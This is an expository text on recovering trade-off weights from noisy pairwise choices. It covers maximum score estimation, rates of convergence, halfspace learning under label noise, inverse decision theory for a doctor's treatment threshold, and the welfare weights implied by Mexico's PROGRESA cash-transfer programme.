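If near-ties never come up, the choices don't determine the weights. *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* proves this for differences of limited size when w·x is always at least some fixed distance from zero. The inequality above explains why. If the vector of differences x never has length above 3 and w·x is always at least 0.5 from zero, any direction within about 4 degrees of the true weights agrees with them on every pair, so all weight ratios from 1.7 to 2.4 fit the choices.

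The same problem arises if an editor cannot perceive small differences and tosses a coin whenever the gap is below 0.5. The record includes near-ties, but the majority choices on them no longer indicate the better draft, and the remaining pairs leave the same range of ratios possible. So the condition "better than random on every problem" is most demanding on the pairs that are hardest to judge.

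### What stays hidden

Even when every condition holds, the observer cannot recover the overall size of the weights, just as with the perfect chooser. Manski and Thompson point out that an analyst can recover it only by fixing the scale of the errors. Without that scale, the observer cannot measure the editor's carefulness separately either. Once the direction of the weights is known, the observer can tell from the record how often the editor picks the worse draft in each pair, but not why. An editor who picks the better draft 73.1% of the time could be a Bradley–Terry editor facing a gap of 1, or one who tosses a coin on 54% of occasions and judges perfectly on the rest.

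Choices also hide the strength of a preference, because a draft with a larger advantage need not win more often. Manski and Thompson simulated choosers whose judgments became noisier as the options' characteristics changed. In one design, the better option wins about 90% of the time when it is ahead by 1, but only about 61% when it is ahead by 4, because the noise has grown faster than the lead. In another, the better option wins equally often however far ahead it is. All of these choosers satisfy the median condition. An observer who used winning shares to measure how strongly people prefer an option would rank some of those preferences in the wrong order.

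If we assume that value is a weighted sum with fixed weights, the direction of those weights implies that a two-point lead in accuracy is worth twice as much as a one-point lead. The conclusion depends on that assumption, because someone who valued each draft at the exponential of its weighted score would rank every pair the same way but assign different sizes to the gaps.

### Whole-number ratings

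Ratings often come in whole numbers, which leaves no continuous outcome. Suppose each difference is a whole number from −2 to 2, giving 25 possible pairs, and the true weights are (2, 1). The editor's majority choice at x = (0, 1) shows that w₂ is positive, and the choice at (1, −1) shows that w₁ exceeds w₂. The choices at all other pairs with a better draft follow from these two facts. For example, the choice at (2, −1) shows only that 2w₁ exceeds w₂. The pairs that are not ties therefore show only that clarity has positive weight and accuracy has more, so the ratio w₁/w₂ could be 1.01 or 100.

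The pair (1, −2) is a tie because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. The editor picks each draft in this pair exactly half the time. Under the median condition, that happens only when the drafts are equal in value, so this pair alone establishes that w₁ = 2w₂.

Komarova (2013), in *Binary choice models with discrete regressors*, derives the tightest possible limits on the weights when every outcome takes separate values, and studies how they change as the values of one outcome become denser. In the editor's case, finer ratings of accuracy alone soon make the tie unnecessary:

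| Steps in which accuracy differs, from −2 to 2 | Ratios left by the pairs that are not ties |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 1, with no upper limit |
| 0.5 | Between 1.33 and 4 |
| 0.1 | Between 1.82 and 2.22 |
| 0.01 | Between 1.98 and 2.02 |

Clarity still differs only in whole points from −2 to 2 throughout the table.

When the ratings are coarse, the usual method, maximum score estimation, makes no use of the tie. It picks the weights that agree with the most recorded choices. At (1, −2), weights that favour A and weights that favour B each agree with half the choices, so with unlimited data the pair has no influence on the result. In any actual record, one draft will be slightly ahead by luck. If it is A, the method returns all ratios above 2, and if it is B, all ratios between 1 and 2. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response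 Models*, prove that even with more data, the estimate keeps landing in one region or the other at random.

Their remedy uses this randomness. A ratio of 2 lies on the border of both regions, so it is in every estimate if borders count, while any other ratio is in at most about half of them. Keeping only the ratios that appear in, say, three-quarters of the estimates therefore leaves just 2. In practice, the analyst simulates repeated samples by resampling the existing record. Khan and colleagues used the method to study which parliamentary seats stayed with the party that held them in the 2019 British general election, and obtained a smaller set of possible weights than maximum score estimation did.

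How much this helps depends on how often real weights produce ties. With whole-number differences up to 2, positive weights give an informative tie only if their ratio is exactly 1/2, 1 or 2. An editor with weights (2.1, 1) would favour A at (1, −2), and the observer would learn only that the ratio is above 2. An earlier version of the paper, *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2022), acknowledges that maximum score estimation goes wrong only for a set of weights with zero volume. Exact ties seem plausible for an editor who follows a rule such as "one error is as bad as two unclear passages", and less plausible for one who judges each case by feel.

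Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming*, assume that ties do not occur. They accept that ties would narrow the range of possible weights, but observed shares rarely equal one half even when the true probability does, so the analyst has to decide how close to one half counts as a tie. An editor with weights (2.02, 1) and Bradley–Terry errors would pick A 50.5% of the time at (1, −2). The analyst would need nearly 40,000 decisions on that one pair to bring the usual 95% margin of error down to half a percentage point.

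Horowitz and Lee instead work with the whole range of weights that the signs allow. For each new pair, they find the lowest and highest value of w·x over that range by solving two linear programs, a standard and fast kind of optimisation. If both values have the same sign, the better option is clear. Otherwise, their rule abstains or picks at random, and they give conditions under which this minimises the worst-case regret.

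For the editor with whole-number ratings, fixing w₁ at 1 leaves w₂ between 0 and 1 if the observer ignores the tie. At x = (1.5, −1), the difference in value is between 0.5 and 1.5, so A is better. At x = (1, −1.5), it is between −0.5 and 1, so the observer has to abstain, although the true weights favour A. The observer can therefore use coarse ratings to settle many new comparisons even when those ratings don't determine the weights.

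### More than two drafts

An editor who picks the better of two drafts more than half the time picks it more often than the other. With three or more drafts, the editor can pick the best one more often than chance and still pick another even more often. Suppose the editor picks draft A 40% of the time, B 55% and C 5%. Random choice would give each draft one third. A and B both exceed that, so an observer who assumes only that the best of J options is picked more than 1/J of the time cannot tell which of the two is best.

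If the observer assumes that the editor picks the best draft more often than any other, B must be the best. Each set of drafts then gives one inequality for each losing draft, and sufficiently varied sets would again determine the direction of the weights, by the same argument as for pairs. Economists usually make a stronger assumption, the rank-order property, which says that the editor picks one draft more often than another exactly when it is more valuable. This also ranks the losing drafts, so three drafts give three comparisons instead of two.

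Manski's 1975 model has this property because it adds independent noise with the same distribution to each option's value, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Komarova credits Goeree and colleagues (2005) and Fox (2007, *Semiparametric estimation of multinomial discrete-choice models using a subset of choices*) with noticing that the noise only has to be exchangeable. The noise terms can be correlated, as long as swapping them among the options leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

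The property can also hold when people make mistakes. In one of Komarova's examples, a person has some probability above 1/J of picking the option that is best after the noise, and otherwise picks among the others with equal probability. A probability above 1/J is enough here because the errors do not favour any particular option.

Uneven errors can make choice frequencies misrank the options even when the best one is chosen far more often than any other. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but on 30% of occasions the editor reads only C and publishes it. If the editor otherwise chooses perfectly, A is published 70% of the time, C 30%, and B never, although B is better than C. With two options, such neglect only moved the threshold away from one half. With three or more, Komarova shows that opposite rankings can produce identical choice probabilities unless the neglect meets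 certain balance conditions, which become more restrictive as the number of options grows.

Near-duplicates can make a worse draft the most frequent choice, even when the editor is careful. Suppose B and a lightly reworded copy of B are both slightly better than A, and the editor's day-to-day noise affects the two versions alike. The editor might prefer either version to A 55% of the time, but in a choice among all three, A would win 45% of the time and each version of B only about 27%. The noise is not exchangeable, because two of the drafts share it. Comparing the drafts two at a time avoids the problem.

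### Preferences without fixed weights

An editor might care a great deal about accuracy in a draft full of errors, and hardly at all once only trivial slips remain. A weighted sum misses this because it assumes that accuracy and clarity trade off at the same rate everywhere. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) proves a version of the result that does not need fixed weights. In its setup, an experimenter, Alice, draws pairs of alternatives at random and asks a subject, Bob, to choose from each pair. She then looks for the preference that conflicts with the fewest of his choices.

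Their assumption about errors is essentially the median condition, except that they assume nothing about what Bob does when he is indifferent. They do not need to, because exact indifference has probability zero in their design. They note that if it had positive probability, as with whole-number ratings, the choices would only partly identify the preference.

The theorem also requires that the random pairs reach every region of the space of alternatives and that Bob's preferences be locally strict. Preferences are locally strict if, close to any pair in which one alternative is at least as good as the other, there is a pair in which it is strictly better. This excludes whole regions of indifference. Without some such restriction, Alice could learn nothing, because a person who is indifferent between all alternatives might make any choices.

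Finally, the preferences Alice considers must form a closed set, so that a sequence of them cannot converge to something outside it. Chambers and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1 and Bob prefers larger numbers. Alice might consider a preference that ranks 0 equal to 1, falls steeply to its lowest point just above 0, and then rises steadily. If that lowest point is below every non-zero number she has tested, this preference fits all his choices among those numbers. As she tests smaller numbers, she can move the lowest point closer to 0. In the limit, she concludes that Bob is indifferent between 0 and everything else, even though 0 is the alternative he likes least.

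When these conditions hold, Alice's estimate converges to Bob's true preference as the number of choices grows. Fixed weights meet the requirements on preferences because the possible directions form a closed set and a small improvement in any outcome that matters makes a draft strictly better. The theorem also covers much less restrictive families of preferences. In one of the paper's applications, people value consumption at several dates, and the analyst assumes only that they discount each date by some factor and that the value of extra consumption stays between two positive limits. The analyst can then check whether the estimated discount factors follow the standard exponential pattern instead of assuming it.

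For the editor, the method would give a ranking of all possible drafts instead of two weights. An observer could use that ranking to find the rate at which the editor would give up clarity for slightly more accuracy, starting from any draft. If the rate were 2 everywhere, fixed weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on clarity would describe the editor.

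## Estimating the weights, and what a logistic model recovers

With unlimited and varied pairs of drafts, the choices of an editor who is better than random on every problem reveal the ratio of the weights. A real record is finite, and on a near-tie the editor may have picked the worse draft more often by luck. Manski's maximum score estimator handles this by counting how many choices are consistent with each candidate direction b and taking the direction with the highest count.

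*Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (Rosen and Ura, 2025) shows that choosing the weights with the fewest disagreements is also a maximum likelihood method. Suppose the observer judges each set of weights by the highest probability it can give the record, under whatever noise on each pair achieves this. A choice that agrees with the weights can then have probability 1, but one that disagrees can have at most one half. Each disagreement halves the highest probability the record can have, so the maximum likelihood weights are those with the fewest disagreements.

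With two outcomes, the search is easy. The count changes only where some pair in the record becomes a tie, as (1, −1.9) does at a ratio of 1.9, so the observer can try one ratio from each interval between such points. With ten outcomes and 1,000 pairs, there can be more than 10²¹ regions to try. The count is flat inside each region and jumps at the borders, so an ordinary optimiser has no slope to follow. Rosen and Ura used mixed-integer programming, which searches such regions systematically but can be slow.

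### How precision grows with data

Maximum score estimates improve unusually slowly as the number of choices, n, grows. Kim and Pollard proved in *Cube Root Asymptotics* (1990) that the typical error of these estimates shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3). The error of a standard estimator, such as a logistic fit when the logistic model is true, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as many choices with maximum score, compared with 100 times as many with a standard estimator.

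A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose the candidate weights are off by a small angle θ. They disagree with the true weights only on pairs in a thin wedge, whose share of all pairs is proportional to θ. These pairs are near-ties, so a Bradley–Terry editor picks the better draft with a probability that exceeds one half by an amount roughly proportional to θ. On average, the true weights therefore match more of the editor's choices than the candidate weights do, with a lead per choice proportional to θ × θ = θ². Of n choices, about θn fall in the wedge, and luck changes the lead by about √(θn) in total, or √(θ/n) per choice. The lead stands out from luck only when θ² is larger than √(θ/n), which means θ is larger than n^(−1/3).

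Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, simulated choosers with two equally important outcomes and logistic errors. The typical error of maximum score fell from 21 degrees with 250 choices to 14 degrees with 1,000. The typical error of a logistic fit, which had the advantage of assuming the correct error distribution, fell from 12 degrees to 6.

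The steady editor, who picks the better draft 73.1% of the time however small the gap, would be much easier to learn from. This editor's choices in the wedge are no closer to coin flips than any others, so the lead is proportional to θ instead of θ². The lead becomes detectable once θ is larger than about 1/n, so ten times the precision takes only ten times the data. Whole-number ratings also avoid the slow rate. Blevins (2015), in *Non-Standard Rates of Convergence*, finds that estimates of the identified set can converge arbitrarily fast when every outcome takes discrete values, though that set may contain a wide range of weights.

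Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, improves the rate by replacing each sudden jump in the count with a curve that rises over a narrow band around b·x = 0. According to Horowitz (1993), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence of Parameter Estimators in the Binary Response Model*, the error then shrinks as n^(−h/(2h+1)), where h is at least 2 and depends on how smoothly choice probabilities are assumed to vary. No estimator can achieve a faster rate under the same assumptions. With h = 2, ten times the precision takes about 316 times the data, and with h = 4 it takes about 178 times. However, the analyst has to choose the width of the band, and the steady editor breaks the smoothness assumption by switching abruptly at a tie.

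### Putting a range around the estimate

Analysts often measure uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing record, repeating the estimate on each, and measuring how much the results vary. Abrevaya and Huang showed in 2005 that this does not work for maximum score. With unlimited data, the agreement rate forms a smooth peak around the true direction. In a finite record it changes in steps, and samples drawn from that record vary around the stepped curve instead of the smooth one.

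Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, repair the bootstrap by correcting the shape of the function that each new sample maximises. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2011), in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, instead draw new choices from a smoothed model of the choice probabilities, which outperformed other versions of the bootstrap in their simulations. The ordinary bootstrap works for Horowitz's smoothed estimator. Horowitz (1996), in *Bootstrap Critical Values for Tests Based on the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator*, recommends it because the usual large-sample formulas can be far off in samples of realistic size.

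Rosen and Ura avoid large-sample approximations. Their test checks whether a candidate set of weights could have produced the record, using only the median condition. Suppose the candidate ratio is 1.5, and the record has 100 pairs on which that ratio favours B but a ratio of 2 favours A. If 1.5 were right, the editor would pick A with probability at most one half on each of these pairs. A fair coin comes up heads 62 or more times in 100 only about 1% of the time, so 62 picks of A would be strong evidence against 1.5. The actual test searches many groups of pairs for the largest excess of this kind. To allow for that search, it compares the result with the largest excess in simulated coin flips.

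The test is valid for any number of choices, even when the ratings are whole numbers or the choices don't determine the weights. In Rosen and Ura's simulations, no method was always best, but theirs never rejected the true weights more often than intended, while some of the others did. They also applied the test to whether commuters in the Washington area drove or took public transport, using 79 commuters from households with no car, 302 from households with one car and 316 from households with two. In all three groups, the 90% ranges for the effects of cost and travel time included both positive and negative values. So if only the median condition is assumed, several hundred choices may reveal little about the weights, even with only three outcomes to weigh.

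These results mostly treat choices as independent. Chiang and Rafi (2026), in *Gaussian Approximation for Maximum Score and Non-Smooth M-Estimators with Multiway Dependence*, study data that fall into overlapping groups, such as by editor, topic and week, where choices in the same group share some of their noise. They find that this shared noise can smooth out the staircase, so the original estimator's error follows the usual bell curve and shrinks at the standard square-root rate. But the sample size in that rate is the number of groups of whichever kind has the fewest, so a million choices by 50 editors count as 50 at most.

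### Learning from flipped labels

Computer scientists study the same problem as learning a halfspace, the set of all x for which w·x is positive. Each choice is a label for the side on which x lies, and errors flip some labels. Under random classification noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, as with the steady editor's 26.9%. Under Massart noise, the error rate can vary arbitrarily from pair to pair but never exceeds a limit η below one half. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, note that uneven error rates arise in human annotation.

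The median condition is slightly weaker, because it lets error rates come arbitrarily close to one half. The Bradley–Terry editor's error rate does so at near-ties, so no fixed η below one half bounds it. Tsybakov noise covers this case by allowing error rates close to one half but limiting how common pairs with such rates are. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, place Tsybakov noise between Massart noise and adversarial noise, where an opponent decides which labels to corrupt.

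If η is well below one half, learning under Massart noise takes essentially no more data than learning from perfect labels, according to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025). The difficulty is computation. Whether any fast algorithm could learn under this noise was an open question from 1988 until 2019. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos then found one, in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, that mispredicts at most slightly more than a fraction η of the labels.

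That guarantee can be poor. Suppose an editor errs 10% of the time on one pair in a thousand and never errs on the rest. The true weights disagree with only 0.01% of this editor's choices, but η is 10%, so the algorithm guarantees only an error rate of about 10%. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can do much better in general, if a problem that some encryption relies on is as hard as cryptographers assume. In their hard cases, the true weights almost never disagree with the labels, yet every fast algorithm has an error rate of at least some fixed fraction of η. So there may be no practical way to calculate the weights, even when unlimited data would determine them.

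The problem is hard when there are many outcomes and the spread of x is specially arranged. With only two outcomes an observer can try every interval, and with many outcomes a well-behaved spread makes the problem easier. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) gives a fast algorithm for a broad family of spreads that includes the bell curve. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm for bell-curve data that works even if error rates may reach one half, but its running time grows quickly as the required accuracy rises. A fixed leaning towards one draft also adds computation, and Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, describe evidence that the problem then cannot be solved in polynomial time, even for bell-curve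 data. Their method checks whether the data meet its assumptions before certifying the answer.

Most of these algorithms aim to predict labels, which is easier than finding the weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues, for example, assume a margin, meaning that no pair is close to a tie. Their algorithm needs about as much data as the best methods for uniform noise. But without near-ties, a learner could predict every choice as well as possible and still get the ratio of the weights wrong.

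### From strong assumptions to weak ones

The observer can assume less than the logistic formula but more than the median condition by supposing that the chance of picking A is F(w·x), where F is an increasing curve of unknown shape that equals one half at zero. The chance of an error then depends only on the gap in value and falls as the gap widens. Chen, Lee and Sung (2013), in *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model under Uncertainty*, point out that methods with an unknown noise distribution usually need some restriction of this kind on how the noise relates to x, whereas maximum score lets that relationship vary freely.

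| Assumption, from strong to weak | What the observer need not know | What varied, unlimited choices reveal | Data needed for ten times the precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | Only the weights | The weights, including their size | 100 times |
| Unknown increasing link | How fast errors fall as the gap widens | The direction of the weights and the shape of the curve | 100 times, with suitable methods |
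| Better than random on every problem | The error rate on each pair | The direction of the weights | About 1,000 times, or fewer if choice probabilities vary smoothly |

If the link is increasing, choice frequencies can be used to compare the gaps in value between options. If A wins 80% of the time on one pair and 70% on another, the gap must be wider on the first. Under the median condition, both figures mean only that A is better.

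### When a logistic fit finds the right direction

A logistic fit can recover the direction of the weights even when the true link is not logistic. Paul Ruud published conditions for this in 1983, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended the idea to many regression models in 1989. The main condition holds if the distribution of x is elliptical, meaning that it looks the same in every direction after a change of scale.

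With an even spread, the reason is symmetry. A logistic fit chooses b so that its predictions match the choices on average, outcome by outcome:

E[(d − F(b·x))x] = 0

Subtracting one half from both d and F(b·x) and rearranging gives

E[(d − ½)x] = E[(F(b·x) − ½)x]

The left-hand side is half of m, the average difference between chosen and rejected drafts. On the right-hand side, every x has an equally common mirror image across the line through b, with the same b·x. The parts perpendicular to b cancel, leaving a vector that points along b. Since the two sides are equal, the fitted weights b point along m.

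If the editor's chance of picking A depends only on w·x, the same cancellation makes m point along w. The fit then recovers the direction of w, but usually not its size. Stretching the axes extends this result from an even spread to any elliptical spread centred on zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove the result for a class of smooth fitting methods, and stress that an elliptical spread is sufficient but not necessary.

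The estimated weights can depend heavily on the spread of pairs. For the steady editor, a logistic fit to the two pairs (1, −1) and (1, −3) gave weights of 2 and 1 instead of the true 1.2 and 1. With an even spread of pairs, the logistic formula would still be wrong, but it would give the right ratio of 1.2.

An even spread doesn't help if the error rate depends on the kind of problem. Suppose the true weights are (2, 1) for accuracy and clarity. The editor picks the better draft 90% of the time when the drafts differ more in clarity, and 60% of the time when they differ more in accuracy. Two mirror-image pairs with the same w·x can now have different error rates, so their sideways parts no longer cancel. With an even spread, m has a direction of about (0.58, 0.72), so the logistic fit makes clarity worth 1.23 times as much as accuracy, when accuracy is really worth twice as much as clarity.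 Maximum score would still approach the true ratio of 2, because this editor is better than random on every pair.

### Reliability mistaken for weight

The mistake can be much larger when the record contains no trade-offs. Suppose the editor with weights (2, 1) sees only pairs in which the drafts differ by one point on a single quality. Checking facts is hard, so the more accurate draft wins 60% of the time. Unclear writing is easy to spot, so the clearer draft wins 90% of the time. The logarithms of the odds give the fitted weights:

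- accuracy: ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41
- clarity: ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

The fit makes clarity worth 5.4 times as much as accuracy. It matches both frequencies exactly, so there is no sign of a problem in the record. For a draft that is one point more accurate and one point less clear, the fitted model predicts a 14% chance of winning, even though that draft is better by 2 − 1 = 1.

A more flexible curve would not solve the problem. Under any increasing link, a draft that wins 90% of the time must have a larger advantage than one that wins 60% of the time, so clarity would still get the larger weight. An observer who assumes only the median condition avoids this error but learns just that both qualities are good, and nothing about the ratio of their weights.

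Direct trade-offs supply the missing information. If the editor picks the more accurate draft more than half the time at x = (1, −1), the median condition implies that accuracy has the larger weight. Further pairs, such as (1, −1.9) and (1, −2.1), would narrow the ratio to around 2. The comparison at (1, −1) also shows that the increasing link is wrong, because no such curve can fit all three majorities and frequencies.

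Adding the trade-offs to a logistic fit may not be enough. If the three kinds of pair are equally common and the more accurate draft wins 55% of the trade-offs, the fit still gives clarity 1.3 times as much weight as accuracy. Accuracy gets the larger weight only if that share is above 65%. The fit balances all the win frequencies, and the 90% figure pulls it towards clarity, whereas the median condition uses only which draft wins more often in each comparison.

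Even so, the trade-offs help only if the editor gets them right more often than not. Suppose the 60% and 90% figures arise because the editor notices a difference in accuracy 20% of the time and a difference in clarity 80% of the time, independently, and tosses a coin after noticing neither. At (1, −1), the editor picks the more accurate draft whenever they notice the accuracy difference, and in half of the 16% of cases where they notice neither difference. That draft is better, but it wins only 28% of the time. The choice rates on single-quality pairs are unchanged, but the median condition now fails on the trade-off, and an observer who relied on it would again conclude that clarity matters more.

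## Decisions under uncertainty: beliefs, measured effects and real cases

An editor who rarely notices differences in accuracy can look like one who doesn't value accuracy. The same confusion arises whenever a chooser has to predict outcomes. A doctor deciding on treatment doesn't yet know whether the patient is having a heart attack, and a government handing out cash grants can't be sure which families will gain most. Choosers act on the outcomes they expect, while analysts usually work with outcomes measured later. An analyst who treats the two as the same can mistake a chooser's wrong belief about outcomes for an unusual trade-off weight.

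### Beliefs that look like weights

Suppose the editor with weights (2, 1) believes that every difference in accuracy is half as large as it really is. To this editor, the difference in value between the drafts seems to be

2 × (½x₁) + 1 × x₂ = x₁ + x₂

The editor therefore makes the same choices as a well-informed editor with weights (1, 1). In general, if a chooser multiplies the difference in each outcome by some factor, an observer can recover only the product of that factor and the weight from the choices. The misinformed editor picks the better draft in 90% of evenly spread pairs, but is reliably wrong on pairs such as (1, −1.5).

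Random misjudgments do less harm, because an editor still satisfies the median condition if, for each pair, they overestimate the gap in value as often as they underestimate it.

Even a rational editor can mislead the analyst. Suppose the editor has only a rough estimate of the difference in accuracy, and half of the variation in such estimates is noise. If true differences and noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, the best guess of the true difference is half the estimate. An editor who uses this guess and gives accuracy twice the weight of x₂ picks A when the estimate plus x₂ is positive. The estimate is above the true difference as often as below it, so the editor's majority choice switches where x₁ + x₂ = 0. An analyst who measures accuracy exactly will conclude that the weights are equal, although the editor has used the available information as well as anyone could. To find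 the true ratio of 2, the analyst would have to use the editor's best guesses instead of the true differences. Pakes and colleagues guard against the same problem by requiring that groups depend only on information the chooser had.

### Inverse decision theory

Inverse decision theory uses decisions a person makes before the facts are known to infer how they trade off two kinds of mistake. Davies, Swartz and colleagues introduced it in 2005 and 2006 to study doctors' treatment decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out when it succeeds and how many decisions it needs.

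In Laidlaw and Russell's main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The probability of an attack is q, given the patient's records and test results. Laidlaw and Russell show that, as long as the right decision is always better than the wrong one, we can rescale the losses from the two possible mistakes so that an unnecessary treatment has loss c and a missed attack has loss 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1.

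Treating the patient has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. The first is no larger than the second when

q ≥ c

The doctor should therefore treat everyone whose risk is at least c. A doctor whose threshold is 10% considers a missed attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because 0.9/0.1 = 9.

This problem has the same form as the editor's. Compared with doing nothing, treatment prevents a missed attack with probability q and is unnecessary with probability 1 − q. If x = (q, −(1 − q)) and w = (1 − c, c), then w·x = q − c, so the near-ties are patients whose risk q is close to c.

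Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer can calculate q for every patient. In the simplest case, the doctor also knows q and applies the threshold perfectly. As with the perfect editor, each decision can narrow the range for c, but finding its exact value requires patients whose risks are arbitrarily close to c on both sides.

The number of decisions needed depends on how common such patients are. Suppose that a share of at least p × ε of all patients have a risk within ε above c, and the same is true below c. The number p is roughly the density of patients near the threshold. The observer can then find c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

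m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(pε)

decisions. The chance that all m patients miss the range just above c is at most (1 − pε)^m, which is less than e^(−pεm). Doubling this to allow for the range just below c, and requiring the result to be at most δ, gives the formula.

If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 369 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Ten times the precision takes ten times as many decisions, as it did for the steady editor. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

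If a perfect test showed which patients were having an attack, q would always be 0 or 1. Every doctor would treat the same patients, whatever their value of c, so nobody could infer c from a record of their decisions. Laidlaw and Russell give the similar example of a traveller with a perfect negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, but a decision about someone with symptoms and no test result shows how the chooser weighs freedom against public health.

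Uncertainty helps identify the threshold c only when it produces cases near c. If every patient had a 50% risk, each outcome would be as uncertain as possible, but we could learn from the decisions only whether c was above or below 0.5.

Observers can also estimate separate thresholds for different groups. To test for fairness, Laidlaw and Russell suggest checking whether a doctor uses the same threshold for insured and uninsured patients. Here too, observers can mistake beliefs for weights. A doctor with c = 0.1 who believes that uninsured patients' risk is half what it really is will treat them only when their true risk is at least 20%, even though the doctor cares equally about both groups.

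### A doctor who ignores some of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who is systematically wrong. They assume the doctor chooses from a limited set of rules, such as those that use blood pressure and heart rate but ignore the electrocardiogram (ECG). The doctor picks the rule with the lowest expected loss and follows it without error.

Suppose a doctor with c = 0.2 sees two groups of patients, whose blood pressure and heart rate suggest risks of 30% and 15%. The doctor treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. But the ECG would show that some patients in the first group have a risk of only 5%, while some in the second have a risk of 45%. An analyst who uses the ECG can't find a threshold that fits these decisions. An analyst who knows that the doctor ignores the ECG can use the 30% and 15% risks instead, and correctly conclude that c lies between them.

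If the observer knows which rules the doctor considers, the formula for m still applies, with these partial-information risks in place of q. The main extra condition is that raising c can only turn treatments into non-treatments. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores, they need a further condition that limits how abruptly the fit of a wrong set of rules can change as c changes. They also need about 100 times as many decisions to get ten times the precision.

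This assumption is neither stronger nor weaker than being better than random on every problem. The doctor who ignores the ECG breaks the median condition by always treating some patients whose risk is only 5%. A doctor who uses all the evidence but errs on a random 10% of decisions violates Laidlaw and Russell's assumption but satisfies the median condition, which would still reveal this doctor's threshold.

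Laidlaw and Russell's assumption implies that the doctor is at least as good as random on average, provided that the rules considered include "treat everyone" and "treat no one". The doctor picks a rule that is at least as good as either of these, and a coin flip does as well as the average of the two.

Laidlaw and Russell showed that assuming only that the doctor's expected loss is close to the lowest possible would not identify c, the risk at which treatment becomes the right choice, even with unlimited data. Suppose that patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a doctor treats everyone whose risk is at least 0.2. If the right threshold is c, the doctor makes the wrong decision for everyone whose risk is between c and 0.2. Each mistake adds a loss equal to the distance between the patient's risk and c, so the average loss rises by (0.2 − c)²/2. If we assume that this extra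 loss is at most 0.005, c could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and a missed attack could be anything from 2.3 to 9 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If we assume only that the doctor does better than a coin on average, c could be anything up to 0.77, so a missed attack could be less than a third as bad as an unnecessary treatment, or vastly worse.

### The values implied by an anti-poverty programme

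Laidlaw and Russell's observer already knows the risks, but for most real policies someone first has to measure the effects. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured the effects of PROGRESA, a programme that began paying cash grants to poor Mexican families in 1997. PROGRESA ranked households by a poverty score. A household could rank high because the programme expected it to benefit a great deal, or because the programme placed more value on a given benefit to that household.

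The programme's staggered start provided a way to separate these explanations. Of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998 and the other 186 joined in 2000. Comparing the two groups in late 1999, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that the grants raised consumption by about 15% and reduced sickness by 0.165 days a month per young child. The average effect on school absences was close to zero. Effects varied widely between households, and consumption rose especially strongly in indigenous households.

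The researchers then looked for weights that could explain the ranking of 7,767 households. In their model, the value of giving a household the grant is

welfare weight × (b₁ × effect on consumption + b₂ × effect on sick days + b₃ × effect on missed school days + 1)

The welfare weight depends on income, household size, indigenous status, and the age and education of the household head. The final 1 is the value of the grant apart from its measured effects. The model adds a random error to the total, drawn from the distribution that gives the logistic formula when there are two options. It therefore assumes much more than that the ranking is better than random.

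The method also requires some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not the weight given to its welfare. Björkegren and colleagues use details of household make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without this restriction, welfare weights alone could explain any ranking based on household characteristics.

The table compares the priority households received with the welfare weights that remain after accounting for the measured effects. Both columns are in logarithms, so zero means no special treatment.

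| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional household member | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Household head completed middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

The programme gave indigenous households much higher priority, but they also benefited so much more that the ranking doesn't imply a higher welfare weight for them and, if anything, implies a lower one. The estimate's large drop from 0.606 is more certain than its negative sign. The estimate becomes positive, though still smaller than the ranking alone would suggest, if the analysis uses only eligibility instead of the full ranking, or measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms.

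Consumption was the only outcome whose weight was clearly different from zero. In the model, about 55% of the programme's value came from the grant itself, 45% from higher consumption and less than 1% from health and schooling. An outcome gets no extra weight in the model if the policy values it exactly as the family does, because the family already took that value into account when choosing how to spend the money. The positive weight on consumption therefore suggests that the policy valued consumption more than the families did.

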